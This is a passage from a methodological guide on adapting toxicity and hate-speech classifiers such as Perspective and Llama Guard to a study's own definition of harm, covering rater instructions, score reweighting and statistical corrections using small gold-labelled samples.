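Alpha measures how well individual raters agree. The merged labels can still be useful when alpha is low, because a majority vote of five is more stable than one person's opinion. Disagreement can also be informative. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) relabelled 1,983 of Jigsaw's comments and found that five ratings per comment were enough to help separate real differences of opinion from mistakes. A team that can get the individual ratings behind a classifier's training data should look at those as well as the merged labels.

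### How far the results apply to the classifiers

A classifier may not reproduce every pattern in its training labels. For example, the raters' toxic label was associated with sarcasm, yet Perspective gave Maddow's sarcastic joke about the fireworks a very low score. A team can therefore learn from the study what kind of labels to expect from these definitions, but not which texts the three classifiers will flag.

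The new dataset also matches the original training data only loosely. Davidson and colleagues never defined "offensive" for their raters, so the new dataset uses other researchers' definition. Aluru and colleagues trained their hate speech model on several datasets with different definitions, while the new dataset uses only one. Davidson's raters had to choose between hateful, offensive but not hateful, and neither, whereas the new raters could apply all three labels to the same comment.

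The researchers also used the three classifiers to help choose both the comments and the raters. About half the comments were predicted by the classifiers to be harmful. To qualify as raters, workers had to give three test comments the same labels as the classifiers did, although the researchers had first checked those labels. Both steps favour kinds of harm that the classifiers already recognise. Harmful comments that all three miss, such as politely worded hate, could appear only in the other half of the sample and may be scarce.

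### Nested terms

Definitions of harm often contain words that need definitions of their own, which Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues call nested terms. "Obscene" is one, because people disagree about what is obscene. Phrases about the author's intentions or readers' reactions are nested terms too. These are especially troublesome because raters usually see only the comment, so they have to guess what its author meant and how readers reacted.

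Perspective's definition of toxicity includes the phrase "likely to make people leave a discussion". It does not specify which people, how many of them, or whether someone who stops replying but keeps reading has left. *Critical Perspectives* (2023), which introduced a benchmark for testing Perspective, had to settle such questions before applying the definition. It counted a text as toxic if some person or group, even a small minority, would be likely to leave after reading it, assuming a context that made leaving more likely and an author who meant harm. A team that assumed an average reader and an ordinary context would count far fewer texts as toxic.

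The raters' instructions were looser than the published definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study of how raters' identities affect their labels, reproduces a rating form of this kind. The form defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, unreasonable or disrespectful, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion" or stop sharing their views. Hartmann and colleagues read the instructions as requiring either rudeness or a likely departure, not both. A rater could also take "or otherwise" to mean that rudeness is one of several ways to make people leave. On either reading, a rater who finds a comment rude can call it toxic without considering whether anyone would leave.

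The difference can be large. Suppose a collection of 1,000 comments includes 40 that are rude and likely to drive someone away, 60 that are rude but harmless to the discussion, as between friends, and 20 that are courteous but likely to drive someone away. Only the first 40 are toxic under the published definition, but all 120 are toxic under the instructions. Raters could therefore label the 20 courteous comments toxic, which would help a team that studies courteous hostility. But they would have to imagine how each comment affects the people it is about, and the form doesn't include any instruction to do that.

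Toxic posts do not always drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding by Saveski and colleagues that toxic conversations on Twitter had larger, wider and deeper reply trees than other conversations. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a study in which hostility towards the opposing political side was the strongest predictor of shares and retweets. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues conclude from Saveski and colleagues' finding that the phrase about leaving a discussion may have had little influence on Jigsaw's raters.

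The evidence doesn't establish that conclusion. Controversial subjects may attract both insults and replies, and the target of an insult may leave while twenty other people stay to argue. The raters may also have tried to predict departures and been wrong. Still, given the reply counts, a high toxicity score is poor evidence that people left. A team that wants to know whether abuse silences the people it targets should measure whether those people stop posting.

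The phrase will remain in use after Perspective is gone, because researchers have begun to copy it into instructions for language models. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) asks models to rate comments from 0 to 100 under Perspective's definition, including the part about leaving a discussion. One version of the prompt also includes the comment being replied to. This gives the model context that Perspective's raters lacked, but the prompt still doesn't specify whose departure counts.

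### Eight questions to ask before reusing a classifier

Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues turned their findings into a decision tree for teams considering an off-the-shelf classifier. In the table, "definition" means the classifier's published definition, and a number in the last two columns shows which question to answer next.

| | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the definition name features that a rater can see in the text? | 2 | 4 |
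| 2 | Does it match the target definition? | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | Does it match in part? | 4 | Look for another classifier |
| 4 | Can the team adjust the classifier to fit better? | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | Is the study mainly about insults or name-calling? | 6 | Do not reuse it |
| 6 | Did the raters' instructions include the definition? | 7 | Look for another classifier |
| 7 | Does the definition contain nested terms? | 8 | Reuse it |
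| 8 | Did the instructions explain those terms, or is there evidence of how raters understood them? | Reuse may be appropriate | Look for another classifier |

A team can answer the first two questions by marking every feature in both definitions that a reader could point to. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues do this with definitions by the political communication scholar Zizi Papacharissi. She counts stereotypes and threats to democracy or other people's rights as incivility, and name-calling, vulgarity and words such as "hoax" as impoliteness. Insults and name-calling predicted the toxic label, so a toxicity score should suit a study of impoliteness better than one of incivility in Papacharissi's sense.

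A team might study polite but dehumanising language about migrants. Its codebook would include comments that describe migrants as animals, a disease or a flood, but exclude slurs and open insults. A typical post would politely compare migrants to an invasive species and recommend "sensible population management".

The team first considers Perspective's toxicity score. Its definition describes how a comment affects readers and does not name features such as comparisons with animals, so the answer to question 1 is no. At question 4, the team finds that it cannot change the model. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest training a new model on differently weighted attribute scores, but none of the attributes is about dehumanisation, and a courteous post may score low on all of them. The team rules Perspective out at question 5 because the study deliberately excludes insults.

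Test results support this verdict. Fortuna and colleagues found that Perspective was better at recognising overt aggression than covert aggression, which often takes the form of insincere politeness. In the 2025 audit, Perspective also missed most of the slur-free hate in ToxiGen.

Next, the team considers a classifier trained on HatEval's hate speech label. HatEval's definition explicitly includes dehumanising immigrants and associating them with animals, so the answer to question 1 is yes. But the definition also covers insults, threats and complaints about government resources, so it matches the team's definition only in part. A single hate speech score does not separate these from dehumanisation. Unless the team can adjust the classifier, it also fails at question 5.

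A closer match might come from *Measuring Hate Speech*, a dataset of 39,565 comments labelled by 7,912 annotators. Its ten labels include dehumanisation, and it also records whether a comment targets people for their national origin or citizenship. Suppose the team finds a classifier trained on the dehumanisation label alone. If the annotators' instructions named comparisons with animals or disease, the answers to questions 1, 2 and 6 are yes. If annotators were asked only whether a comment was dehumanising, that word is a nested term, and the team has to find out how they understood it. Because the dataset is public, the team can read the comments rated most dehumanising. If nearly all of them also contain many slurs, the classifier may have learned to detect slurs.

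The tree is harder to apply to guard models. The team could rewrite Llama Guard's policy to cover dehumanising language, so the answer to question 4 is yes. Question 6 is whether the raters' instructions included the definition, but they could not have, because the team has only just written it. The team needs to know whether a guard model follows a new policy, and none of the eight questions covers that.

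Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues have not tested the tree with the teams meant to use it, and they call for studies that do. These might show that people disagree about the answers. Question 3, for instance, sets no minimum for how much two definitions must share to match "in part", and a team keen to use a free tool will probably find some resemblance.

Read strictly, the tree also rejects classifiers that could be useful. For Perspective, the answer to question 1 is no even if a team wants to study toxicity exactly as Jigsaw defines it. If the study is mainly about insults, Perspective passes question 5 but is likely to fail question 8, because Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues think Jigsaw probably gave its raters too little guidance on what "leave a discussion" means. That is a good reason not to use the score to measure how many people leave, but a weaker reason not to use it to find rude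 comments, since Perspective usually ranked toxic election tweets above harmless ones.

A classifier can also seem to fit a study's definition and still perform badly, as Bielik-Guard did on Gajewska's misogyny data. The tree can save a team from testing classifiers that plainly don't fit, but the team needs gold labels for a sample of its own texts to estimate the sensitivity and false positive rate of a classifier that seems to fit.

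## Can the classifier's scores be reweighted to fit the study's definition?

When a study's definition of harm only partly matches a classifier's, researchers can sometimes still use the classifier by moving the threshold, switching to another attribute, or combining several attributes into a new score. These adjustments take little work because they leave the classifier unchanged. But they help only if the classifier's scores already differ between texts that meet the study's definition of harm and texts that don't.

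Suppose a team studies language that dehumanises social groups or calls for their exclusion, whether the wording is rude or polite. The table shows invented Perspective scores for four posts, with a weighted score in the last column.

| Post | Toxicity | Identity attack | Insult | 0.8 × identity attack + 0.2 × insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profane rant at nobody | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Polite dehumanising claim | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
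| Coded call for expulsion | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Harmless remark | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Under the team's definition, the dehumanising claim and the call for expulsion are harmful, and the rant and the remark are not. A toxicity threshold of 0.7 flags only the rant, so it gets three of the four posts wrong.

### Moving the threshold

The simplest adjustment is to change the threshold *t* in the rule

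flag a text if *s* ≥ *t*,

where *s* is the score. This takes no training, but the team needs gold labels for some of its own texts to choose *t* sensibly. If it wants to estimate a rate, it can pick the threshold at which false alarms and misses are equally numerous, because the measured rate in the sample then equals the true one. If it plans to read every flagged text anyway, it can afford a lower threshold.

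A higher threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) describe raising the threshold of their Polish safety classifier, whose first version flagged too many texts as crime-related. After the change, the smaller model's false positive rate on real user prompts fell from 1.20% to 0.63%, and the share of its flags that were correct rose from 67% to 78%. On 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, its sensitivity fell from 70% to 56%. The developers attribute the whole difference to the threshold. But a measure of ranking that doesn't depend on the threshold also fell slightly, from 0.974 to 0.959, so something else may have changed too.

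Changing the threshold does not change how the classifier ranks the texts. The rant scores 0.85 for toxicity and the dehumanising claim 0.45, so any threshold low enough to flag the claim also flags the rant. For the same reason, no threshold worked well on Gervais and colleagues' congressional tweets.

Moving the threshold has little effect for some classifiers. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) found that Llama Guard 3's scores were almost all close to 0 or 1, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag mostly the same texts as one of 0.5. Perspective's scores were more evenly spread.

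### Choosing a closer attribute

A team can also keep the rule but take *s* from another attribute. In the example, an identity attack threshold of 0.5 flags the dehumanising claim but not the rant. Choosing this threshold requires no more gold labels than choosing a toxicity threshold.

Jin and colleagues compared the two attributes on GPT-HateCheck, a set of test sentences about seven social groups. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the sentences, which include both hate speech and harmless texts that resemble it, such as counterspeech. Identity attack was more accurate for every group:

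| Group | Accuracy, toxicity | Accuracy, identity attack | Sensitivity, identity attack | Sensitivity after correction for group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 64.6% | 73.1% | 62% | 78% |
| Trans people | 77.2% | 89.7% | 85% | 82% |
| Gay people | 86.4% | 89.5% | 95% | 86% |
| Black people | 74.8% | 87.9% | 97% | 84% |
| Disabled people | 69.7% | 70.7% | 55% | 75% |
| Muslims | 89.2% | 93.6% | 95% | 94% |
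| Immigrants | 55.9% | 68.9% | 58% | 69% |

The attributes' scores differed most for harmless profanity, abuse of individuals and reclaimed slurs, all of which scored high for toxicity and low for identity attack. None of these is hate speech under the dataset's definition, so identity attack fits that definition better.

But an attribute closer to the study's definition can still perform poorly. About two-thirds of the sentences are hateful, so flagging all of them would be right about 67% of the time. If the share is similar for each group, the identity attack attribute was barely more accurate than that on sentences about immigrants and disabled people.

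Identity attack scores also depend on which group a text mentions. Jin and colleagues scored seven versions of sentences such as "I hate immigrants", changing only the group. The scores tended to be higher for gay people, Black people and Muslims than for women and disabled people. The researchers calculated each group's average deviation and subtracted it from the scores in GPT-HateCheck, which amounts to giving each group its own threshold. This narrowed the range of sensitivity across the groups from 55–97% to 69–94%.

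Such a correction would matter to a team that compares hatred of women with hatred of Muslims, because the classifier would otherwise miss far more of the hatred of women. But the team would have to know which group each post is about. GPT-HateCheck includes this information, but collections of real posts usually don't. The correction also made almost no difference to Llama Guard 3, since few of its scores were near the threshold.

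### Mapping and merging categories

If several of a classifier's categories fall within the target definition, a team can merge them by taking the highest score:

*s* = max(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ).

Inan and colleagues applied this formula to all of a tool's categories, but a team with a narrower definition of harm can include only the categories that fit. This requires no training data. The team must still judge which categories fit, which Inan and colleagues warn can be subjective. Some harms also match none of the tool's categories.

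Merging categories also combines their false alarms. If five categories each wrongly flag 2% of harmless texts, and their errors are independent, the merged score wrongly flags almost 10% (1 − 0.98⁵).

A mapping's success depends on how closely the categories correspond. Antypas and colleagues tested three tools on their tweet dataset, which has a category called "conflictual language" for attacks, whether or not they concern a protected characteristic. They mapped Perspective's toxicity attribute, OpenAI's hate and harassment categories, and Llama Guard 2's hate category to this category. The F1 scores were 0.64 for Perspective, 0.63 for OpenAI and 0.16 for Llama Guard 2. Perspective and OpenAI did at least as well as the best model trained on the dataset, which reached 0.62.

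Llama Guard 2's low score is probably largely due to the mapping, because hatred based on protected characteristics is only one part of conflictual language. The tool could evidently handle tweets, since its F1 for sexual content was 0.76 after Antypas and colleagues merged three of its categories. Their paper's main text mentions 12 Perspective attributes, but its appendix maps only four, so another team could not be sure of repeating the test exactly.

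A team should test its mapping on other kinds of harmful text as well as on harmless text. When Inan and colleagues measured how well outside tools recognised each harm, they left out texts from other harm categories, and they caution that this can make the results too optimistic. In the invented example, leaving out the rant would hide the toxicity score's worst mistake.

Even on this lenient test, Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint ranked prompts about weapons only slightly above safe prompts, because neither had a category for illegal weapons. Perspective scored 0.05 and OpenAI's endpoint 0.04 on a measure where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.02.

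### Combining attributes with chosen weights

Instead of taking the highest score, a team can give each attribute a weight and add up the results:

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ.

It then flags a text if *S* is at or above a new threshold. In the example, the team gives identity attack a weight of 0.8, insult 0.2 and toxicity 0. The rant scores 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08, and the dehumanising claim scores 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, the team flags the claim but not the rant.

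With these weights, a post with an insult score of 0 needs an identity attack score of at least 0.625 to reach the threshold, while a post with an insult score of 1 needs only 0.375. The insult score can't reach the threshold alone, because it adds at most 0.2. If the team doesn't think that insults make dehumanising language more harmful, it should use the identity attack score alone, which already separates the rant from the claim.

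Choosing weights requires no training data, but the team needs gold labels to check whether the weights work. Perspective's scores are uncalibrated, and one attribute may often reach 0.5 while another seldom does, so a weight of 0.8 does not make an attribute four times as important as one with a weight of 0.2. Picking weights by hand also gives the team more chances to get the result it hoped for. It can guard against this by fixing the weights and the threshold before comparing any groups or periods.

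A weighted score is more useful if the features it combines describe the harm in detail. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024) introduces a moderation system that lists the possible harms and benefits of an AI system's behaviour, including who is affected and how likely, extensive and immediate each effect is. A simple model with visible weights then combines these features into a safety judgement. Users can adjust the weights by hand or fit them to labels from a particular person or group. For example, a team that cares mainly about harm to bystanders could in principle give that more weight, which it couldn't do with Perspective's attributes.

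### Learning the weights from gold labels

If the team has enough gold labels, it can use logistic regression to find the weights that predict them best. The model is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ.

Here *p* is the estimated probability that a text is harmful under the target definition, and *b* is a constant that the regression also learns. Suppose the regression gives a constant of −5 and weights of 8 for identity attack, 2 for insult and 0 for toxicity. The dehumanising claim then has *z* = 1.4 and a probability of about 0.80, and the rant has *z* = −4.2 and a probability of about 0.01.

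These weights put the posts in the same order as the hand-picked ones, since 8 and 2 are in the same proportion as 0.8 and 0.2. But the output is now a probability under the study's own definition, unlike a raw Perspective score. That probability is valid only for texts like those the team labelled.

A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten examples of the rarer class per weight, so nine attributes require at least 90 harmful texts. If 5% of the collection is harmful, the team would have to label about 1,800 randomly chosen texts. With far fewer harmful texts, the regression may overfit, meaning it would fit chance patterns in the sample and do worse on new texts. The team should therefore keep some gold labels out of the regression and test the result on them.

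Correlated attributes make the weights unstable. Suppose the toxicity and insult scores are identical in every labelled text. Then 3 × toxicity fits the labels as well as 5 × toxicity − 2 × insult. But on a new post with a toxicity score of 0.8 and an insult score of 0.2, the two formulas give 2.4 and 3.6. Using fewer attributes or penalising large weights in the logistic regression reduces the problem. Interpreting the weights as findings is also risky, because a negative weight for insult need not mean that insults make a post less harmful.

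Two papers from 2021 trained classifiers on Perspective scores, but neither is strong evidence that combining the scores helps. In *Hate Speech Detection in Clubhouse*, Mansourifar, Shi and colleagues (2021) transcribed more than 50 hours of conversation about the Israel-Palestine conflict on Clubhouse, an audio chat app. They labelled 468 sentences, 122 of them as hate speech. Logistic regression had an F1 of 0.906 with nine Perspective scores and 0.675 with word counts.

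That comparison favors the Perspective scores, because 468 sentences is very little data for learning what individual words mean. Mansourifar and colleagues also don't describe how they split the sentences into training and test sets, and they did not test the toxicity score alone. In their statistical analysis, toxicity accounted for about 63% of the variation in the labels, identity attack for another 9%, and the other seven attributes for about 2% altogether. The analysis appears to add the attributes one by one, so any variation that toxicity shares with the other attributes is counted under toxicity, but those seven still added little. The labels are also open to question, since one sentence listed as hate speech is mainly a complaint that the speakers' connection is cutting out.

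Mansourifar, Alsagheer and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Perspective Scores on Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on the Perspective scores of one set of tweets and tested them on another. When they balanced the training data with artificial examples of hate speech, sensitivity and F1 improved for all six types of classifier, but precision improved for only three. Lowering the threshold might have had a similar effect. The paper's statistical tables give identical figures for two datasets, so at least one table is probably wrong.

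A study's definition of harm can even be one person's view. Kumar and colleagues report that tuning a toxicity classifier such as Perspective to individual raters can improve its accuracy by 86% on average. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a relative gain that large is possible only if accuracy starts below 54%, which means the untuned classifier must have been wrong about half the time for many of these raters.

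### What reweighting cannot recover

The coded call for expulsion and the harmless remark have the same three scores, so reweighting the scores cannot separate them. Neither can a more complicated formula or a neural network that receives only these scores. If 1,000 posts share the scores and ten of them are coded calls, the team can either flag all 1,000 and accept 990 false alarms, or flag none and miss all ten.

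Real posts rarely have exactly the same scores, so a flexible model may separate a coded call at 0.081 from a harmless remark at 0.079. But the difference is probably an accident of wording and won't help the model classify new posts.

Before fitting any weights, a team can estimate how serious this problem is by counting the harmful texts in its gold-labelled sample that score low on every attribute. If 30 out of 100 harmful posts score below 0.1 on all attributes, and nearly all harmless posts do too, no weights will raise sensitivity much above 70% without causing many false alarms. Such posts are likely to be common in studies of implicit hate, as Perspective's results on ToxiGen suggest.

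### Training a new model on the reweighted score

Users cannot change the weights inside Perspective. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues therefore suggest that a team score a sample of texts with Perspective, reweight the attributes, and train its own model on the result. The new model *f* learns to predict the weighted score *S* directly from the text *x*, for example by minimizing the sum of (*f*(*x*) − *S*)² over the sample. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues do not test the idea, but they advise anyone who tries it to document every change and check each attribute's definition for vague terms.

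As long as Perspective is running, a new model has little advantage over calculating *S* directly, which is easier and adds no further error. A team's own model is useful when the team can no longer use Perspective or is not allowed to send its texts to an outside company.

The team needs thousands of scored texts, but no human labels for the training itself. For comparison, Wróbel and colleagues trained their Bielik Guard models on at most 6,285 texts, which took about two hours on A100 graphics processors. If 66% of volunteers considered a text hateful, they trained the model to predict 0.66 instead of "yes". The team can likewise train on *S* itself instead of on flagged and unflagged texts, and choose the threshold later.

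Antypas and colleagues used a simpler version of this approach with a single attribute. They scored more than 50 collections of abusive language for sexually explicit content with Perspective, then used the scores to train their own classifier.

A model trained this way learns Perspective's mistakes along with its correct judgements. The coded call for expulsion enters the training data with a score of 0.09, so the new model learns to treat such posts as harmless, even though it takes their text as input. The team needs gold labels to test the model, because testing it against more reweighted scores would only show how well it imitates them, as with HarmFormer.

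The new model could still be a good starting point for further training on gold labels. Inan and colleagues took Llama Guard, which had already learned Meta's policy, and trained it on ToxicChat, which defines harm differently. They also trained Llama 2, the general language model from which Meta built Llama Guard, on the same data. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the data to do about as well as Llama 2 did with all of it. A model that has learned one definition of harm therefore seems to learn another more easily.

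### After Perspective closes

A team that wants to train a model on Perspective's scores has to collect them before Jigsaw closes the service at the end of 2026. After that, it can still reweight its saved scores, provided it saved every attribute. If it saved only toxicity, it can only move the threshold. The published archive of Perspective scores may help teams that work with the same public datasets.

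For new texts, the closest replacement is Detoxify, which also returns separate scores for attributes such as insult and identity attack. A team would have to learn its weights again, because the two tools can score the same text differently. Detoxify's documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues quote, warns that the model scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". A profane rant aimed at nobody would probably also score high for toxicity in Detoxify, so the team would again have to rely on other attributes.

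A team can merge or weight the category scores from OpenAI's endpoint in the same way. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI may change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" at any time. Weights fitted to the old scores may not fit the new ones, so a long-running study should periodically rescore a fixed set of gold-labelled texts to check whether the weights still work.

A guard model normally gives one overall judgement. A team can get a separate score for each category by running the model on each text once per category, with only that category in the prompt, as Inan and colleagues did with Llama Guard. If most scores are close to 0 or 1, as Jin and colleagues found for Llama Guard 3's hate category, each category will usually add either nearly its full weight or almost nothing to the weighted total.

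## What can a small relabelled sample achieve?

A team with 100,000 texts, too many to read, can usually still label a random sample of 500 under its own definition of harm. It can use those labels to estimate how often the classifier is wrong and correct the study's results. This works even when the classifier's definition fits the study's badly, but the corrected result is then hardly more precise than one based on the 500 human labels alone.

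### From codebook to gold labels

The team first turns its definition of harm into a codebook, replacing vague words such as "dehumanising" with features that a coder can see in the text. The team also decides how to label cases that classifiers often get wrong, including quotations, counterspeech, jokes and reclaimed slurs.

The codebook should also specify how much context coders see. *"You" Is Not Toxic* compares two sets of labels for replies to news comments. Raters who saw each reply alone called 7.2% of the replies toxic, while raters who also saw the comment being answered called 1.2% toxic. These were different raters, so context may not explain the whole gap, but a team that doesn't specify the context could get either rate.

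Two people then try the codebook on a few dozen texts, discuss their disagreements and rewrite unclear rules. They leave these texts out of the final sample because they have adjusted the rules to fit them.

The team draws the final sample at random, giving each text a known chance of being picked. In the simplest design, every text has the same chance, which is 0.5% for 500 texts out of 100,000. If the team instead picks recent texts or keyword search results, it doesn't know what the sample represents, and none of the corrections below will help.

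Two coders label every text independently, without seeing the classifier's label, which could sway them. If the study relates harm to an outcome, such as whether the target stopped posting, the coders shouldn't see the outcome either. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends this blinding for any regression on AI-made labels. The coders resolve disagreements by discussion, or a third person decides. At half a minute per text, each coder needs about four hours.

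The team can now compare its gold labels with the classifier's. In an invented example, the classifier flags 12% of a collection of 100,000 texts, and the labelled sample looks like this:

| | Flagged by the classifier | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful by the gold label | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Harmless by the gold label | 40 | 430 | 470 |
| Total | 60 | 440 | 500 |

The classifier's sensitivity is 20/30, or 67%, and its false positive rate is 40/470, or 8.5%.

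Labelling only flagged texts turns up more harmful ones per text labelled, but it can't show how many harmful texts the classifier missed. In the example, the team would find that a third of flagged texts are harmful, which makes 4,000 of the 12,000 flagged texts in the collection, and would report a rate of 4%. But 10 of the 440 unflagged texts in the sample are harmful too, which suggests about 2,000 more among the 88,000 unflagged texts in the collection. The team would therefore leave out about a third of the harmful texts.

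### Correcting a rate

Rogan and Gladen published the oldest of the usual corrections in 1978, for medical screening tests. It solves the formula for the measured rate for the true one:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

In the example, this is (0.12 − 0.085) / (0.667 − 0.085), or 6%, half of what the classifier reported.

The formula is valid only if the sensitivity and false positive rate apply to the collection being measured. Estimating both rates on a relabelled random sample from that collection meets this condition. Some researchers take the rates from an earlier study instead, which saves labelling but gives a wrong estimate if the rates differ on the new texts. The classifier must also do better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, because otherwise the formula's denominator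 is zero or negative.

The correction fails when the classifier flags very little. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of chatbot transactions in which an automated judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula would give an estimate of zero or less for this batch, and it gives a negative estimate whenever the measured rate is below the false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to count similar pairs of review comments, set negative estimates to zero.

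A second correction, the difference estimator, needs no error rates. It adds the average gap between human and classifier labels in the sample to the classifier's rate over the whole collection:

corrected rate = classifier's rate + average of (human label − classifier label).

A harmful label counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0. The gap is +1 for the 10 texts that only the humans called harmful, −1 for the 40 that only the classifier flagged, and 0 for the rest. The average gap is −30/500, or −6 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 12% − 6%, again 6%.

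This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combine many machine predictions with a few human labels. It assumes that the sample is random and the gold labels are correct, but nothing about the classifier, which could even be worse than guessing.

The 6% is uncertain because another 500 texts would have given a somewhat different estimate. The standard error measures how much such estimates typically vary, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. The difference estimator has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the team ignored the classifier and just counted the 30 harmful texts out of 500, they would also get 6%, but with a standard error of only 1.1 points. The difference estimator is less precise here because the classifier's 40 false alarms add more noise than its 20 correct flags remove.

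The remedy is to give the classifier less weight:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (classifier's rate over all texts − classifier's rate in the sample).

With *λ* = 1 this is the difference estimator, and with *λ* = 0 it does not use the classifier. If the sample contained 14% flagged texts instead of 12%, it would probably contain too many harmful texts, and the formula would lower the estimate by *λ* times two percentage points. The best *λ* is close to the share of flagged texts that are harmful minus the share of unflagged texts that are harmful. Here that is 33% − 2%, or about 0.31, and the standard error falls to about 1.0.

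| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) | Human labels that would be equally precise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 6% | 2.3 | 110 |
| Difference estimator | 6% | 1.4 | 290 |
| Human labels alone | 6% | 1.1 | 500 |
| Weighted difference estimator | 6% | 1.0 | 610 |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is the least precise because it divides by the difference between two estimated error rates, which magnifies the noise in both. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that the Rogan-Gladen estimate is never more precise than the difference estimator in large samples. They also prove that no standard method is more precise than the weighted version for a simple rate.

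One test applied the methods to people's choices between two chatbots' answers, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The 90% intervals for one chatbot's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with the difference estimator and 27 to 30 with the weighted version. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points, so adding the judges, some of which were barely better than chance, did not narrow the intervals.

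### What a classifier is worth

If the collection is much larger than the sample, a classifier makes *n* human labels worth about

*n* / (1 − *r*²)

labels, where *r* is the correlation between the classifier's labels and the gold labels. In the example *r* is about 0.43, so 500 labels are worth about 610. The classifier saves the team from labelling 110 more texts, which would take two coders just under an hour each.

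A classifier that fitted the definition would save the coders far more time. If it flagged 27 of the 30 harmful texts and only 3 harmless ones, *r* would be about 0.89, and 500 labels would be worth nearly 2,500. The two coders would each save more than 16 hours.

Accuracy is a poor guide to this value. The classifier in the example agrees with the humans on 450 of 500 texts, or 90%, yet adds little. A classifier that flagged nothing would be right on 94% and add nothing. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) makes the same point about surveys, where the precision of the corrected result depends on how hard the model's errors are to correct, not on how accurate the model is. It recommends dividing human labels between questions in proportion to the square root of that difficulty. A team that measures several kinds of harm could use the same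 rule to decide which kinds need more labels.

Removing bias and adding precision are separate benefits. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found that a few human answers could remove much of the error in simulated survey results even when the simulations contained too little information to replace any human answers. With a badly mismatched classifier, nearly all the information in the corrected estimate therefore comes from the gold labels.

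TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore advise researchers to try manual coding first. If a team only wants to know whether more than 3% of texts are harmful, the 500 labels are enough, since their 95% interval runs from about 4% to 8%. If the labels aren't enough to answer the team's question, the team can reuse them to correct for the classifier's errors.

### Comparing groups

To compare two forums, a team should relabel a sample from each and correct each measured rate separately. Applying the same error rates to both can make a false difference larger. In the earlier example of two communities with 5% harmful posts each, the measured rates were 12.5% for the one with more swearing and 4.9% for the other. The classifier's sensitivity was 0.6 in both, and its pooled false positive rate was 0.06. With these rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives 12% for the first community and −2% for the second,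 so the false gap grows from 7.6 to 14 percentage points.

The same thing happened with real comments in *"You" Is Not Toxic*. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged many harmless comments that address someone as "you", which are more common deep in a thread. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies according to the model's labels, but fell by 0.12 according to the human labels. Correcting for the model's overall error rates increased the estimated rise to 2.02 points per level. This kind of correction moved the result further from the human one in 56% of 441 combinations of classifier, dataset and finding.

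Separate corrections avoid this error but need more labels. With 250 labels from each of two forums and about 6% harmful texts in both, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 percentage points, so the team could not tell a forum with 5% harmful texts from one with 7%. Crayton applied the Rogan-Gladen formula separately to two of the prompts in the experiment on unsupported claims. The difference between them shrank from 11.3 to 3.2 points. The interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to support any conclusion.

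### Correcting a regression

A regression can relate harm to many variables at once, such as a politician's gender, party and number of followers. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extend the difference estimator to this case under the name design-based supervised learning. Each text gets a pseudo-label:

pseudo-label = *g* + (*R* / *π*) × (*Y* − *g*).

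Here *Y* is the gold label, and *g* is a prediction of it from the classifier's output and any other useful information. *R* is 1 if humans labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and *π* is the probability that the team sampled the text.

For an unlabelled text, the pseudo-label is the prediction. For a labelled text, the formula adds the prediction's error, multiplied to represent all the texts the team didn't label. With a sampling probability of 0.5%, the multiplier is 200. If *g* is simply the classifier's label, a harmful text that the classifier missed gets a pseudo-label of 200, and a harmless text that it flagged gets −199. These values aren't meaningful for a single text, but they average exactly 6% over the whole collection in the invented example. The team then runs its regression on the pseudo-labels instead of the classifier's labels.

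The method requires every text to have a known sampling probability above zero, so researchers can't label only the flagged texts. The probabilities can differ between texts. The prediction *g* doesn't have to be accurate, though a more accurate one gives narrower intervals. To keep *g* from memorising the gold labels, the researchers use cross-fitting. They split the texts into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four.

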